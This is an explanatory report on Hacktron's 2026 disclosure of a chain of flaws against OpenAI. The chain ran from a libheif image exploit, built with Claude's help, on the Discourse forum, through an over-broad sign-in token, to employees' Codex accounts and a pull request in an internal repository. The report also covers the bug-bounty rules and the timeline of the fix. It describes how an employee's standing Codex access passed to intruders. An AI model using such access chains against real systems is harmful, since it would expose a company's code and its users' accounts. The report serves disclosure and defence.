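# How OpenAI handled Hacktron's 2026 vulnerability report

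## What happened, and how are security flaws normally reported?

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, broke into the public help forum of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Through the forum they found a way into OpenAI employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, the company's AI coding tool, and from one employee's Codex account they reached OpenAI's internal code. They reported this privately to OpenAI on 25 July. OpenAI confirmed a fix the same day, about 14 hours later, and paid them $6,500 on 1 September. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), a post on Hacktron's blog, made the case public on 13 September. Those are the online handles of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini.

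Hacktron reported the flaw privately in July, and the award and publication followed in September. Many accounts blur these dates, mostly because the press covered the story late. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), a story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, appeared on 18 September. So did Collins (2026), *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, on TechRadar, with a headline saying that hackers had "just breached" the company. OpenAI had fixed the flaw nearly eight weeks earlier. Readers who think the break-in happened in September will also misjudge how fast OpenAI acted, since the fix came within a day of the report and the award took 38 days.

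### The companies and the people

Zayne Zhang, Mohan Pedhapati and Harsh Jaiswal founded Hacktron after careers in competitive hacking. The company is building an AI platform that continuously checks software for weaknesses during development. In May 2026 it raised $2.9 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI-powered Cybersecurity*. The university's venture arm provided part of the money. Jaiswal, the chief research officer, led the work on OpenAI with Pedhapati, the chief technical officer, and Rahul Maini. The work was part of a wider project the team had begun some months earlier to look for flaws at the companies that build the most capable AI models.

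The researchers all had experience with this kind of work. Hacktron credits Pedhapati with finding critical flaws in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, and in Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity. For researchers like these, reporting flaws is a business as well as a public service. Hacktron says Pedhapati's team earned $170,000 of the more than $1 million that the web company Vercel paid to people who found ways past one of its firewalls.

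Discourse is the name of both a widely used open-source forum program and the company that makes it. OpenAI's forum, community.openai.com, ran on that program and was hosted by Discourse. The break-in used flaws in two systems with different owners. The first flaw was in how the forum software handled uploaded images, and Discourse had to repair it. The second was in "Sign in with OpenAI", a single sign-on system that lets people use one account to log in to several services, and only OpenAI could repair it. So Hacktron sent two reports on 25 July, one to each company.

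Most of the headlines mention Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, because the researchers used its Claude models to find and exploit the image flaw. Anthropic has no role in Hacktron's timeline of the reporting process.

### From discovery to publication

Companies that invite outsiders to look for flaws usually publish rules first. The most important rule is the scope, which lists the systems and kinds of testing that the company permits and rewards. Researchers who stay within it normally get safe harbor, the company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith. A July 2024 version of the rules on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page offered safe harbor for research "conducted according to these guidelines", which told researchers to test only in-scope systems and use only their own accounts. A researcher who came across confidential data had to stop, report it at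 once and delete every copy. OpenAI withheld safe harbor from anyone who attached threats or demands to a report. The wording may have changed by July 2026, which matters when judging whether Hacktron followed the rules.

Many websites keep a small file at a standard address that tells researchers where to report security flaws. OpenAI's file lists its Bugcrowd page, an email address, an encryption key and a disclosure policy. OpenAI also has a separate channel for security incidents, which accepts encrypted reports. A good report describes the flaw, gives the steps for reproducing it and often includes a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the flaw is real. Hacktron's proof of concept was a pull request, which is a proposed change to code, opened in OpenAI's internal repository from the employee's account.

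The next step is triage, the first review of a report, in which someone decides whether it is valid, how serious it is and who must act on it. Many reports turn out to be misunderstandings or repeats. For example, ChatGPT can run Python code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and people who run a command there sometimes believe they have broken into a server. OpenAI's rules therefore required anyone claiming to have escaped the sandbox to include the output of a command that identifies the machine, and showed what a harmless result looks like so that researchers could check for themselves. OpenAI promised credit only to the first person to report a given flaw, and only if the report led it to change something.

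A valid report then gets a severity rating. Bugcrowd's standard scale runs from P1, the most serious, to P5, which covers informational findings that OpenAI doesn't pay for. OpenAI started from that scale but reserved the right to raise or lower a rating based on how likely or damaging it judged the flaw to be, and it promised to explain any downgrade. Public notices about flaws in widely distributed software commonly use a different, ten-point scale. The researcher's payment generally depends on the rating, and the company uses it to decide which flaws its engineers need to fix immediately.

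How quickly a flaw can be fixed depends largely on where the faulty code runs. A company can repair a login system on its own servers without users having to install anything. Fixing software that thousands of others have installed is harder because each of them has to update it, so its maker usually publishes a security advisory, which describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Discourse published one on 28 July, so anyone who ran a Discourse forum could have known about the image flaw about seven weeks before Hacktron wrote publicly about OpenAI's accounts.

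Companies that pay for reports usually do so after confirming the finding, and the amounts vary widely. In November, two months after Hacktron received its $6,500, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's top payout is now $172,000, for exceptional critical findings.

Under coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, a researcher tells the owner of a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which would let attackers learn of the flaw before anyone could repair it, and never publishing, which would leave other users of the same software unaware of it and give the owner less reason to hurry. OpenAI's 2024 rules asked researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving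 a report. Hacktron published after 50 days. It left out the link to its pull request because OpenAI asked it to, which suggests that the two had discussed the text beforehand.

### What Bugcrowd and HackerOne do

Most of these reports go through a few intermediaries. Bugcrowd, which OpenAI uses, and HackerOne, which Discourse uses, run reporting programs for other companies. Each platform publishes the client's rules, receives reports, keeps the correspondence in one place and handles payments. It also gives clients access to many researchers who already have accounts there, and its public rankings give those researchers a reason to care about their record.

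The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* quoted Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, who called the first response to OpenAI's program "noisy". Clients pay Bugcrowd in large part to sort useful reports from the rest, but they keep the most important decisions. Under the 2024 rules, OpenAI had the final say on priority and reward.

### Paid programs and unpaid policies

A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under the company's rules. A disclosure policy tells people how to report a flaw and what treatment they can expect, but doesn't by itself offer payment. When OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, it described the payments as an addition to disclosure commitments it had already made, and its contact file still points to both a disclosure policy and Bugcrowd.

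When a flaw falls outside a bounty program's scope, the owner may welcome the report and fix the flaw the same day, but still owe the finder nothing. Hacktron's case was partly like this. OpenAI says that the forum was outside its bounty program and that the $6,500 was for the flaw in its own login.

OpenAI also finds flaws in other people's software. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it set out its policy for reporting them to the software's owners because, it said, growing AI capabilities would make coordinated disclosure necessary.

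### Security flaws and harmful outputs

AI companies receive reports of security flaws, as makers of forum software do, but they also receive complaints about harmful outputs. A security flaw lets someone do something the system's owner never authorized, such as reading another person's files or using their account. A harmful output is a bad answer from a model, such as instructions for a crime or a confident falsehood, and a model can produce one even when no one has bypassed the system's security.

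OpenAI has treated security flaws and problems with model behavior separately from the start. Its early bounty program covered cloud systems, plugins and connections to outside services, but not the behavior of the language models. OpenAI's reason, given in the 2024 rules, was that model problems are seldom "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often call for long research. People who had gotten ChatGPT to ignore its safety training (a "jailbreak") had to use a separate form and could expect no bounty, unless the jailbreak also had a security effect that OpenAI could verify directly.

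OpenAI has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks of abuse and harm that do not count as security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that it also runs on Bugcrowd and pays up to $7,500. The program covers AI agents, including Codex, that act for a user or access data as that user.

*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report to OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' personal and health information. A model can also invent private-looking details about people who do not exist, and an outsider can't always easily tell these from a real leak. Whoever reviews such a report therefore has to work out whether there was a breach. Uzonyi calls the handling of his case a triage failure. OpenAI reopened his submissions, rated the finding P1 and paid $2,000.

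Hacktron's finding raises no such doubt, because the researchers took over accounts and did not have to make a model misbehave. One of the accounts belonged to an employee, and Codex did what it would have done for that employee.

### Where the record comes from

Nearly all the detailed information about the case comes from Hacktron, which sells security services and for which a dramatic break-in at a famous company is excellent advertising. The post by rootxharsh and colleagues is on the company's website, which has a button for booking a demonstration, and it invites firms that may have the same image flaw to get in touch. Since the autumn, Hacktron has also had an opposing interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. On 6 November, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron on testing its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to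 Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The post predates that announcement by almost two months, but anything Hacktron publishes about OpenAI from now on will be about a partner.

Discourse acknowledges the image flaw in its advisory. The flaw has the public identifier CVE-2026-32882, and Trent (2026) reports in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that Discourse gave it a severity score of 8.8.

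OpenAI has confirmed less than Hacktron has reported. In a comment on the award, which Hacktron reproduces in its timeline, OpenAI said the money "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The comment acknowledges that there was a flaw on OpenAI's side and that OpenAI paid for the finding, but leaves out how the login flaw worked, how many employees it exposed and what the researchers could see. The Hacker News, a security news site, noted on 19 September that OpenAI had not publicly described the flaw, and it cited Hacktron as the source for the 14-hour fix.

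The press coverage adds little independent evidence because much of it is based on Hacktron's post. For example, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), a clear account for general readers on the blog of the security firm Malwarebytes, links to the post and follows its version of events.

There are reasons to believe Hacktron's account on the main points. It gives the number of its pull request and the time of OpenAI's reply, down to the second, and OpenAI could check both against its own records. OpenAI's comment disputes which part of the work earned the award but does not dispute the break-in. Hacktron's claims about how much further the researchers could have gone deserve more caution. It writes that it compromised several employees' accounts, and that people connect services such as Slack and email to ChatGPT and Codex, so the possible reach was "huge". The actions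 it describes were more limited: it opened one harmless pull request through one employee's Codex account, then stopped testing.

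## How could a flaw in a forum open OpenAI's internal code?

Hacktron's researchers chose the forum because it accepted "Sign in with OpenAI", and rootxharsh and colleagues write that this made them suspect a break-in there could lead into OpenAI's other services. To test this, they first had to take over the forum's server. They had looked at Discourse's own code before and found it a hard target, so this time they examined the other software Discourse depends on.

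Their post lists nine steps from the uploaded image to OpenAI's code. The table groups the important ones by the organization that could have fixed them.

| Step | What went wrong | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | libheif mishandled a specially made image | libheif's developers |
| Operating system | Debian's packages lacked a fix that already existed | Debian |
| Forum server | Discourse passed uploaded images to the faulty decoder | Discourse |
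| Login | A forum login could open the same person's ChatGPT and Codex accounts | OpenAI |
| Code access | An employee's Codex account could reach internal code on GitHub | OpenAI |

### From an uploaded image to the forum's server

Discourse checks most uploaded pictures with a small tool called FastImage. FastImage can't read HEIF, the default format for iPhone photos, so Discourse handed those files to ImageMagick, a common image conversion program. ImageMagick used libheif to decode them, so a file uploaded by a forum member could reach libheif.

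Decoders like libheif often have serious flaws. Their developers write them in C and C++, which largely rely on the programmer to keep a program within its assigned memory. A malformed image can make a faulty decoder read or write outside that memory. Reading too far may crash the program or leak data. Writing too far is more dangerous, because an attacker can sometimes use it to take control of the program.

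With help from Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers made an image that gave them this control. By 06:00 UTC on 25 July they could run commands on the forum's server and had administrator access to the forum.

Discourse hosted the forum and was responsible for maintaining that server. Users weren't always sure of this. In *OIDC Error for OpenAI Discourse forum*, a thread on Discourse's support site about a failed login, one person advised contacting OpenAI instead.

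### Why an existing fix had not reached the forum

libheif's developers had already corrected the code before the break-in, but sources disagree on when. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the developers changed the vulnerable code in 2025 without recording the change as a security fix. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, also puts the fix about a year before the discovery, although her article wrongly places the break-in in June. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, checked Hacktron's account against the public advisories and gives a later date. He identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-32882, which became public on 19 May 2026 and which libheif's developers fixed in version 1.22.0. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-32882* (2026), has the same date and lists every version up to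 1.21.2 as vulnerable.

The two dates may well refer to different changes in the code. The official record describes a flaw that only lets the decoder read outside its memory, whereas Hacktron says its flaw allowed both reading and writing. Hacktron also writes that "some particular security fixes" were missing from the forum's copy of libheif, so the attack may have relied on more than the flaw in the official record. Going by either date, the fix was available at least 67 days before the break-in.

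A fix in libheif doesn't reach servers automatically. Many servers get such libraries from Debian, an operating system whose stable releases keep the same software versions for years. Debian's developers usually backport security fixes, which means copying them into the older version. They first have to know which changes in a new version affect security, and they can easily miss one that nobody has labeled as a security fix.

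Even a fix labeled as a security fix can be delayed. Debian's *CVE-2025-68431* covers an earlier flaw in how libheif overlays images. libheif's developers fixed it in version 1.21.0, but Debian classed it as a "Minor issue" that didn't justify its own security update. Debian eventually included the fix in a single update for twelve libheif flaws, including CVE-2026-32882. Cornelißen dates the update to 8 August, two weeks after Hacktron's report. Debian's *DSA-6417-1* shows that the update applied only to Debian 13.

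The forum used Debian 12. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), citing Hacktron's post, reports that Discourse had built its software package on Debian 12 and that Debian 12 and 13 both lacked the backport at the time. Accounts of the libheif version conflict, however. Trent says that the forum ran libheif 1.19.7, and Cornelißen says this version came with Debian 12. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* instead lists version 1.15.1 for Debian 12, and still marks it as vulnerable after the August update. If the forum did run 1.19.7, its copy probably came from somewhere other than Debian 12's standard packages, which would make Discourse more responsible for keeping it current.

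Discourse distributes its forum as a Docker image, a bundle of the program and the parts of the operating system it needs. The libheif library in the image stays at the version it had when someone built the image. Hacktron therefore warned people who run their own Discourse forums that an update through the web interface might not replace libheif, and that they had to rebuild the whole installation. Cornelißen points out that a security scan of Discourse's own list of dependencies would not have found libheif, because it came in with ImageMagick and Debian and isn't on that list.

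Deutscher says the delay happened because Discourse did not apply the patch. Discourse did build the bundle and run the server, but she omits the unlabeled change and the missing backport, which made the problem much harder for Discourse to notice.

### Why there are two severity scores

The official record rates the libheif flaw at 7.1 out of 10, while Discourse's advisory has a score of 8.8. The 7.1 is for the library alone, where a malicious image could crash a program or leak a little of its memory but not alter any data. Discourse rated the danger to its forums, where an uploaded image could let an attacker run commands on the server. On this scale, a flaw that gives anyone with an ordinary account full control of a system over the internet normally scores 8.8. That fits *HEIF Heist*, Hacktron's project page for its wider research on image decoders, which describes the Discourse attack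 as requiring an account.

OSV's *CVE-2026-32740* (2026) covers a separate flaw in the same versions of libheif, which can be confused with CVE-2026-32882 because both score 8.8. The separate flaw does allow writing outside the decoder's memory, which is closer to what Hacktron describes, but Trent and Cornelißen both connect the forum with CVE-2026-32882.

The ratings for CVE-2026-32882 gave administrators little reason to hurry. In May the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw's technical impact as "partial". On 18 September, eight weeks after the break-in, GCVE's page still listed a standard estimate of about 0.3% for the chance that attackers would use the flaw within the next 30 days.

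Neither score reflects OpenAI's login. Someone who read only the libheif and Discourse notices could not have known that, on this forum, the flaw could give an attacker access to ChatGPT accounts.

### The login flaw

When someone uses "Sign in with OpenAI" on another site, OpenAI checks who they are and issues a token, a piece of data that works like a temporary pass. A forum needs the token only to identify the user. But according to OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), an automated summary of a SecurityWeek article, whoever controlled the forum's server could also use the tokens to enter the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in. Trent adds that people who had already signed in didn't need to click on anything for this to happen.

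OpenAI was responsible for this part of the chain because it decided what its tokens allowed. Discourse could have protected its server better, but it had no control over what OpenAI's systems accepted from someone holding a token. OpenAI could also close the route into its accounts while the forum software was still vulnerable. OffSeq reports that OpenAI narrowed the permissions and canceled the affected tokens and sessions. OpenAI confirmed its fix on 25 July, two days before Discourse had one ready for the image flaw.

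Trent and Cornelißen both relay Hacktron's point that an attacker could have reached the same accounts by breaking into any service that used the same login. This is reasonable if OpenAI issued equally powerful tokens to those other services. But Hacktron demonstrated it only on the forum, and it is not publicly known how many other services were in the same position. If there were others, repairing only the forum would have left employees' accounts open to anyone who could break into one of those services.

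Hacktron writes that any user logging in to the forum, not just OpenAI employees, could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Bradbury notes that this could have affected many people, since OpenAI uses the forum for community support. Hacktron reports entering only employees' accounts.

According to Hacktron, its researchers reached internal code because an employee had already connected Codex to it. They don't describe logging in to any internal system directly. Deutscher writes that the same login system manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems, which is a broader claim than Hacktron's account supports.

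### What the pull request proved

Codex can only work on a company's code if someone gives it access. The employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's organization on GitHub, a service where companies store code and work on it together. The researchers told the employee's Codex to open a pull request in openai/openai, which Johnson (2026), in *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw*, describes as a central library of code that many projects share. Trent says the proposed change was to a README, a text file that explains what a project is. The researchers didn't need a flaw in GitHub or Codex for this step.

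The pull request is strong evidence of access, because outsiders can't normally open one in a private repository. It is weaker evidence of control over OpenAI's products, because a pull request only proposes a change. Companies usually require someone to review a change before it becomes part of the code, and Hacktron doesn't report trying to bypass that review.

The researchers say they used a pull request to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. According to OffSeq's summary, OpenAI's review found limited read access to the private repository's metadata and commits (records of saved changes). The two accounts are compatible, since Codex would have had to read something from the repository to propose a change to it.

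The repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Deutscher relays. This describes what an intruder could have found there, and doesn't mean that Hacktron read any of it.

In two places, Hacktron claims more than it demonstrated. The first is the HEIF Heist page, which lists a "dump" of OpenAI's private repositories among the things the image bug "could have allowed". This is loosely worded, because the image bug alone gave access only to the forum. Still, a hostile intruder with the same Codex account could plausibly have copied a good deal of code, since reading code is one of the tool's basic functions. How much would have depended on the employee's permissions and how soon OpenAI noticed.

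There is less evidence for the second claim, about Slack, email and other connected services. Hacktron doesn't say that these employees had connected any of them. OpenAI's review found no confirmed access to Slack messages, according to OffSeq. A different intruder might have been able to read those messages, depending on whose account they entered.

Sources also disagree about how many employees' accounts the researchers entered. Bradbury and Deutscher mention one, while Hacktron writes "multiple" in its post, and Johnson and OffSeq also use the plural. The most likely explanation, which matches Hacktron's account, is that the researchers entered several employees' ChatGPT accounts but used only one person's Codex to reach GitHub. Since Hacktron has first-hand knowledge, "several" is the better-supported answer, although the public evidence from the pull request covers only one.

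### Was this a failure of patching and identity design?

Trent argues that the attention to Claude has distracted people from two ordinary security failures. One was poor patching, since a public forum ran a decoder without an existing fix. The other was poor identity design, since a community site login should never have led to accounts with access to internal code.

Trent calls the login flaw the difference between "a crashed image worker" and a path into the private code. He is right that this flaw let the researchers into OpenAI. If OpenAI's tokens had only identified people, the researchers would have controlled the forum but had no route from there to employees' accounts. His description does understate the first half of the attack, because the researchers had full control of the forum's server before they used the login flaw.

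It is harder to blame OpenAI for the patching failure, as Trent's title does. OpenAI didn't write libheif, package it for Debian or maintain the server. Trent accepts that only the login defect was OpenAI's, yet he also blames the company for the year in which the decoder fix went unlabeled, which was outside its control. OpenAI did control how much it trusted a server that another company ran. Letting people use their OpenAI accounts there would have been fairly safe if the tokens had given only narrow access.

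Better patching might not have been enough either. HEIF Heist describes exploitable flaws in several generations of libheif, including versions 1.22 and 1.23, and some had no fix when Hacktron found them. A forum that had installed the new version in May could still have been open to a similar attack. Trent's advice to run image decoders in a sandbox is more useful, because a sandbox limits damage from flaws nobody has found yet.

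OpenAI had one more chance to stop the intrusion, at the connection between Codex and GitHub. The employee had given Codex lasting access to internal code, so anyone who took over the account got that access too. If OpenAI had required a fresh identity check before Codex could open internal code from a new session, the researchers might have gotten no further than the employee's account, despite the token flaw.

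## How did the report reach OpenAI, and how quickly was the flaw fixed?

Hacktron sent its first report to OpenAI several hours before the researchers entered any employee's account. They later added the evidence from those accounts to the same report, and OpenAI confirmed a fix the same day. rootxharsh and colleagues give the time of each step in UTC. The table adds the time in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and how long after each step OpenAI confirmed the fix.

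| 25 July, UTC | San Francisco | Step | Time until OpenAI confirmed a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | 22:00–23:00 on 24 July | The researchers take control of the forum | About 17 to 18 hours |
| 08:00–10:00 | 01:00–03:00 | They submit a report through Bugcrowd | About 13 to 15 hours |
| 13:30–15:30 | 06:30–08:30 | They enter employee accounts, open the pull request, update the report and message friends at OpenAI | About 7 to 9 hours |
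| About 15:30 | About 08:30 | They stop all testing | About 7 hours |
| 22:49:45 | 15:49:45 | OpenAI replies that it has fixed the issue | |

Hacktron doesn't give the hour of its separate report to Discourse.

The researchers had control of the forum for two to five hours before they told OpenAI. They write that they first confirmed that the problem affected other OpenAI products, then agreed on how to disclose it. They entered the employee accounts between three and a half and seven and a half hours after submitting the report, and their timeline shows no reply from OpenAI in between. They say they wanted to demonstrate the practical impact, but that doesn't establish whether OpenAI's rules allowed more testing at that point.

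Some accounts change this order. In Trent's, the researchers opened the pull request, stopped, and then reported the flaw. Readers of that version will assume that OpenAI had the full evidence from the start, and will measure the time to the fix from the wrong point.

### Counting the hours

Most coverage says that OpenAI fixed the flaw in about 14 hours. Hacktron says the fix came "roughly 14 hours after the initial submission", which would put the submission at around 08:50 UTC. But Hacktron gives only a two-hour window for the submission, so the fix could have taken anywhere from 12 hours 50 minutes to 14 hours 50 minutes. Measured from the employee access, it took between 7 hours 20 minutes and 9 hours 20 minutes.

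Which count is fairer depends on what the first report contained, and Hacktron's post is ambiguous about this. According to the timeline, the team submitted the report after confirming the "cross-product impact", which suggests the report already covered the login flaw, perhaps with a test on the researchers' own accounts. OpenAI could then have started work on the flaw right away. But the researchers also write that they immediately reported "the initial vulnerability" to OpenAI and Discourse, which sounds more like the image flaw alone. If so, OpenAI learned about the login flaw only from the update and fixed it less than nine and a half hours later.

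The longer count is safer to use because the timeline is more specific than the sentence about the initial vulnerability. Also, even from a report about the forum alone, OpenAI would have learned that an outsider controlled a server where its employees signed in. Both counts are maximums, since OpenAI may have finished the repair before it wrote back.

All these figures come from Hacktron. An article on a Japanese security news site, *OpenAI 従業員のChatGPT・Codexアカウントを乗っ取り内部リポジトリへ到達 Hacktronがlibheif RCEとSSO設定不備を連鎖* (三村, 2026), attributes the 14-hour figure to Hacktron. Bradbury gives the same figure without attribution, which makes it look better confirmed than it is. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* says only that OpenAI responded promptly. Hacktron probably copied the exact time of OpenAI's reply from the message. The other times are rounded to the half hour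 and may be reconstructions.

Even by the longest estimate, OpenAI fixed the flaw quickly for a weekend. The first report arrived on Saturday 25 July, between one and three in the morning in San Francisco, and the update came at about the time people there were getting up. If the engineers started then, they fixed the flaw within a normal working day. They may have started sooner, because OpenAI has staff in other time zones.

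Trent, who otherwise criticizes the company, calls the response "real incident response", but adds that speed after the report doesn't excuse the login design that made the report necessary. The 14 hours don't show how long the accounts had been exposed, which depends on when OpenAI started giving the forum such powerful tokens. Neither company has published that date. 三村 found no evidence that real attackers had used the flaws.

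### The messages on X

While updating their Bugcrowd report, the researchers also "reached out to friends at OpenAI" on X (formerly Twitter). They don't say how many people they contacted, what they wrote or whether anyone answered.

Hacktron had practical reasons to contact a friend inside OpenAI. It was early on a Saturday, and a report on Bugcrowd may wait for a first reviewer, who then has to find the right engineers. A friend can call those engineers directly. OpenAI's internal code also now contained an unexplained pull request under an employee's name, and anyone who found it could reasonably have taken it for a real attack. Hacktron's timeline doesn't mention using OpenAI's separate channel for security incidents.

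When the researchers sent the messages, the first report was at most seven and a half hours old, and for most of that time it was night in California. The timeline therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the formal channel was failing and that the friends rescued the report. Hacktron doesn't complain of being ignored, and thanks OpenAI for its "attention to detail and fast resolution". The company sells security services, so it has reasons to be polite, but it didn't have to thank OpenAI.

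The timing also doesn't show that OpenAI's bounty program can get a critical flaw fixed in 14 hours by itself. Hacktron updated the report and wrote to its friends within the same two hours, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Neither did if OpenAI's engineers had been working on the flaw since the first report, which is possible. OpenAI confirmed the fix in a reply to the Bugcrowd report, so whoever handled the report knew about the fix by 22:49. But that person could have heard of the problem from a colleague who had received a message on X.

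It seems less likely that OpenAI noticed the intrusion by itself. According to Trent, Hacktron said that of all the companies in its wider research on image decoders, only Shopify noticed the testing. But that testing mostly made image processors crash, and a strange login to an employee's account might be easier to spot.

The history of the Bugcrowd report could settle most of this by showing when someone first opened the report and when they passed it on. Without it, the 14 hours are good evidence of how fast OpenAI can repair its login once the right people know, but much weaker evidence of how fast a stranger's report would reach those people. Hacktron's researchers had friends at the company, and Pedhapati had already found critical flaws in its browser.

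### What OpenAI changed

Hacktron's timeline records only that OpenAI called the issue fixed. OffSeq reports that the repair narrowed permissions, canceled tokens and ended sessions.

OpenAI needed all three measures. Narrowing the permissions protects people who sign in afterwards, but an existing token can keep its old permissions until it expires or OpenAI cancels it. Anyone who had copied tokens from the forum's server could have kept using them. Canceling the tokens might still leave an intruder logged in, because a session can outlast the token that started it, so OpenAI also had to end the sessions.

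This repair makes sense, which is one reason to believe the summary. The summary also describes the findings of OpenAI's own review, so the information probably came from OpenAI through SecurityWeek. The text is automated, however, so it still calls for some caution. OffSeq tells users and employees to make sure their tokens "are revoked and updated", although it also reports that OpenAI had already canceled the affected ones.

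OpenAI has published little to check this against. On 18 September, 三村 looked for a detailed technical advisory from the company and found none. *Security*, OpenAI's list of its security posts, shows nothing about the case between 26 August and 30 September.

It is unclear which tokens OpenAI counted as "affected". It might have canceled only those Hacktron used, those of every employee who had signed in to the forum, or those of all forum users. Only the last would have fully protected the public, because Hacktron says anyone who logged in there was at risk. An earlier intruder could have taken tokens that Hacktron never touched.

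It is also unclear whether OpenAI changed the design of its login or only a setting. Hacktron calls the flaw a "misconfiguration", and a company can correct a wrong setting in a day. Trent wants community logins kept separate from the accounts people use for work. Narrower tokens would provide much of that separation if OpenAI applied them to every service that accepts its login, but the public information covers only the forum. A full redesign would probably have taken longer than a day, so any redesign likely came after the fix that OpenAI confirmed on 25 July.

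OpenAI also hasn't said whether it cut back what an employee's Codex can reach. *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, a Chinese news report by 李, adds Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive to the services that Hacktron says an affected account might be linked to. Ending a session doesn't remove those links, so another intruder could use them. 三村 advises companies to give AI agents as few such permissions as possible.

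It is also unclear from the published accounts whether OpenAI suspended "Sign in with OpenAI" on the forum while it worked. Suspending it would have quickly stopped new tokens from reaching a server that an outsider controlled, though it would have done nothing about the old ones. This would have made sense even after OpenAI's own fix, since Discourse didn't have its repair ready until Monday 27 July, at least 25 hours later. If the login stayed open over that weekend, people were signing in to a forum that another attacker could still have broken into, and only the new limits on the tokens protected their accounts.

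There is no public sign that anyone outside OpenAI repeated the attack to check that the fix worked. Hacktron says it stopped all testing at about 15:30, more than seven hours before OpenAI confirmed the fix, and its timeline lists no later tests. OpenAI may well have run its own. Hacktron evidently believes the fix worked, since it says the danger to forum users ended in the summer, but it doesn't say how it knows.

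### From the fix to the publication

OpenAI paid the award on 1 September, 38 days after the report, and marked the report as resolved the same day. Hacktron doesn't explain the long gap between "fixed" and "resolved". OpenAI may have spent the time reviewing what the researchers had reached, making further changes to the login or deciding what to pay, or it may have left the paperwork until last. The delay put no accounts at risk if the July fix was complete.

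Hacktron's post is dated Sunday, 13 September, 12 days after the award and 50 days after the report. CBS News also dates it to that Sunday.

Hacktron removed the link to the pull request because OpenAI asked it to. This is the only visible sign that the two coordinated on the text. Hacktron doesn't say whether OpenAI approved the rest or asked for other cuts.

Readers can easily reconstruct the redacted link. GitHub builds a pull request's address from the organization name, repository name and request number, and Hacktron gives all three near the top of the same post. The link would be useless to most people because GitHub doesn't show the contents of private repositories to outsiders. OpenAI may have wanted to keep a clickable link to its internal code out of a post that many people would read, including its own employees, who could open it.

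## What has OpenAI said publicly, and whom did it have to tell?

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not published its own account of the break-in. Its known statements total a few sentences, nearly all of which reached the public through Hacktron or the press.

The only passage in OpenAI's own words is its comment on the award, in which it declined to give any credit for testing the forum. OpenAI wrote it in the Bugcrowd report, which outsiders can't read, and rootxharsh and colleagues copied it into their timeline. They paraphrase OpenAI's other two messages, in which it confirmed the fix and asked for a link to be removed. There is little reason to doubt the quotation, because it is mildly embarrassing for Hacktron, which could have left it out, and there is no sign that OpenAI has disputed it.

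The Wall Street Journal broke the story in the general press on the evening of 17 September, four days after Hacktron's post. In *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has resolved the issues Hacktron found. This is imprecise, because one of the two flaws was Discourse's to repair. Сизов also describes the attack as part of OpenAI's bounty program, but OpenAI wrote the opposite in its comment. CyberScoop also asked OpenAI for comment, but Johnson's article of 18 September contains no reply, possibly because OpenAI had not answered before it was published.

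OpenAI's most informative statement is also the hardest to trace. According to OffSeq's summary, OpenAI found that the researchers had only limited access to the repository's metadata and commits. CBS News, giving Hacktron's side, reports that the researchers retrieved "key data on where the source code was stored and managed". That sounds like metadata, so the two sides seem to agree roughly on what the researchers saw.

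| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | It had fixed the issue | Hacktron's paraphrase |
| 1 September | The award was for the login flaw only | Hacktron's quotation |
| By 13 September | Hacktron should remove the link to the pull request | Hacktron's paraphrase |
| After Hacktron's post | Its review found limited access to code records | OffSeq, summarizing SecurityWeek |
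| By 21 September | It had resolved the issues | Сизов, drawing on TechCrunch |
| 6 November | It would work with Hacktron | EconoTimes, reporting OpenAI's announcement |

OpenAI's security news page has nothing on this case, but in August it carried two posts whose titles refer to security incidents or outside tests involving the company's own models. No public post about the case by a member of OpenAI's security staff has been found either.

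On 2 November OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defenses. The announcement of its partnership with Hacktron followed four days later. The EconoTimes article on the partnership doesn't mention the July break-in, when Hacktron got in through the kind of connection it will now test.

### What users and employees heard

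There is no public record of OpenAI telling forum users about the risk to their ChatGPT accounts. It may have written to some of them privately, and a message to a small group could easily have gone unreported. If it had written to everyone who had logged in, someone would probably have mentioned it publicly, since many of them are developers who post about OpenAI.

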